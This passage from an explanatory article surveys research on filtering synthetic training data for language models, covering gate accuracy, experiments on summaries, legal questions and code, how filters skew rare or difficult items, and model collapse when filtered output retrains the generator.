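The gate's quality matters more when the dataset is finite, as real ones are. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, models trained on data filtered by a weak gate did best with about 10,000 examples and got worse with more.

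They also tested a harder task, calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix. The generator was right only 20% of the time. A new model trained on ten million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, while a perfect gate nearly doubled accuracy. To beat the generator, the gate had to pass all the correct answers and no more than about 54% of the wrong ones, which gives a purity of only about 32%. The 50% limit evidently doesn't apply here, probably because the wrong answers differ from one another, whereas a task with two labels allows only one wrong answer per example.

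Their third experiment, on news summaries by Llama 2, was less encouraging for reference-free filters. A model trained on the eighth of the synthetic summaries closest to human-written references beat one trained on the full human-written set. Without references, selection by Llama 3, the better summariser, was about as good as picking at random. Llama 2's own selection did better and produced a model that outperformed the original generator. Feng and colleagues suspect that it favoured examples that are easy to learn from. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better gate, at least when it selects text by the probability it assigns to it.

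### Positive and null results from practice

Other experiments mostly favour filtering, though the gains vary. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared filtered with unfiltered training examples for models that answer questions about images. Removing the filter lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 73.0% to 72.2% on one test and from 63.3% to 58.8% on another. On the second test, training only on the lowest-rated synthetic examples gave 57.5%, only slightly worse than training on the unfiltered examples.

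*S³-R1* (2026) trains a model to search for information in several steps, using synthetic questions modelled on ones that are hard to answer. The model did worse without a verification step, since some of the synthetic questions were noisy or unsolvable. Even with verification, a model trained only on synthetic questions, without the original ones, made no progress.

By contrast, *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns speech into question-answer pairs. Cleaning and refining the text raised an LLM judge's quality scores but did not make the text more useful for retrieval. The researchers point out that most work on data selection tests a score only by using it to select data and then showing that the trained model improves. Their null result concerns refinement, not filtering, but it is a warning against using a judge's score as proof that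 a dataset has improved.

The gains from filtering are largest when much of the unfiltered data is wrong or unanswerable, as the arithmetic predicts. They are small when the generator is already good, as in MultiSynFact's ablation, where the gain was half a point. Few of the experiments separate the effect of removing bad items from the other changes a filter makes. In the German legal project in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, for example, filtered questions at four levels of difficulty raised Gemma 3's score on civil-law questions from 36.8% to 76.4%, while a simpler unfiltered set raised it only to 46.6%. But the filtered set was also larger and more varied, and nobody trained a model on its unfiltered version.

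### Rare and difficult items

A gate that passes some kinds of good item less often than others changes the mix of items in the dataset. Suppose that a tenth of the claims concern an unusual subject and a gate passes 50% of them but 90% of the rest. The unusual claims' share falls from 10% to 5.8%, and a second gate with the same pass rates reduces it to 3.3%. Refuting claims became scarce in MultiSynFact this way.

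The German legal filter did something similar to difficult questions:

| Level | Before | After | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what a provision says | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2: the same in a client's words | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3: application to a scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4: several provisions combined | 441 | 441 | 0% |

The rejection rate more than doubles from level 1 to level 3. The paper says that rejections were concentrated in the two lower levels, which is true of the counts because those levels have more questions. Scenario questions fell from 22% of the dataset to 19%. The filter may have been right to reject the ones it did, since an answer about a scenario can easily go beyond the text of the statute. A person would have to read some of the rejected questions to find out.

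The filter rejected no questions at level 4, which is suspicious. These are the hardest questions to write, and a filter with even a 1% chance of rejecting each one would have had only about a 1% chance of passing all 441. The published filtering prompt is written for questions about a single clause, so it may not have worked properly on questions that combine several.

Strict tests can also remove useful variety from code. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that overly rigid checks on synthetic programs discard valuable solutions, but using no checks lets low-quality programs dominate.

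### When filtered data trains the next generator

A gate's biases accumulate if the developer repeatedly generates text, filters it and trains the generator on what passes. Yi, Liu and colleagues studied this loop in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), starting with a simple regression model. Their gate accepts only data that roughly fits its own estimate of the correct answer. They prove that with enough data in each round, the model converges to the gate's estimate rather than the truth. A stricter gate only speeds up this convergence.

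Early rounds can still help because a model trained on little real data has large random errors, which filtering reduces. If the gate is slightly biased, the model improves at first, then levels off or gets worse as the bias becomes the main source of error.

Yi and colleagues saw this pattern with generated images of handwritten digits. They began with 500 real images and in each round kept the 10% of generated images that a gate scored as most realistic. They applied this quota to each digit separately so that the easiest digits to draw wouldn't dominate. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the best model reached 21.2 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Part of the gap arose because the gate rejected hard-to-generate styles more often, which a quota per digit can't prevent. With gates trained on fewer real images,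 the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

The strong gate had seen all 60,000 real images, so the loop gave the generator information it lacked. In a similar experiment with news summaries, the gate compared each summary with a human-written reference. Neither experiment shows that a generator can keep improving by filtering its output through a judge that has no more information than the generator.

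Quotas are a sensible precaution even for a single round, but they protect only the groups the developer thought to define. If the generator handles a group poorly, a quota can also fill that group with bad items. When the gate removes a large share of a group, labelling a sample of the rejected items shows whether to lower the threshold or fix the generator.
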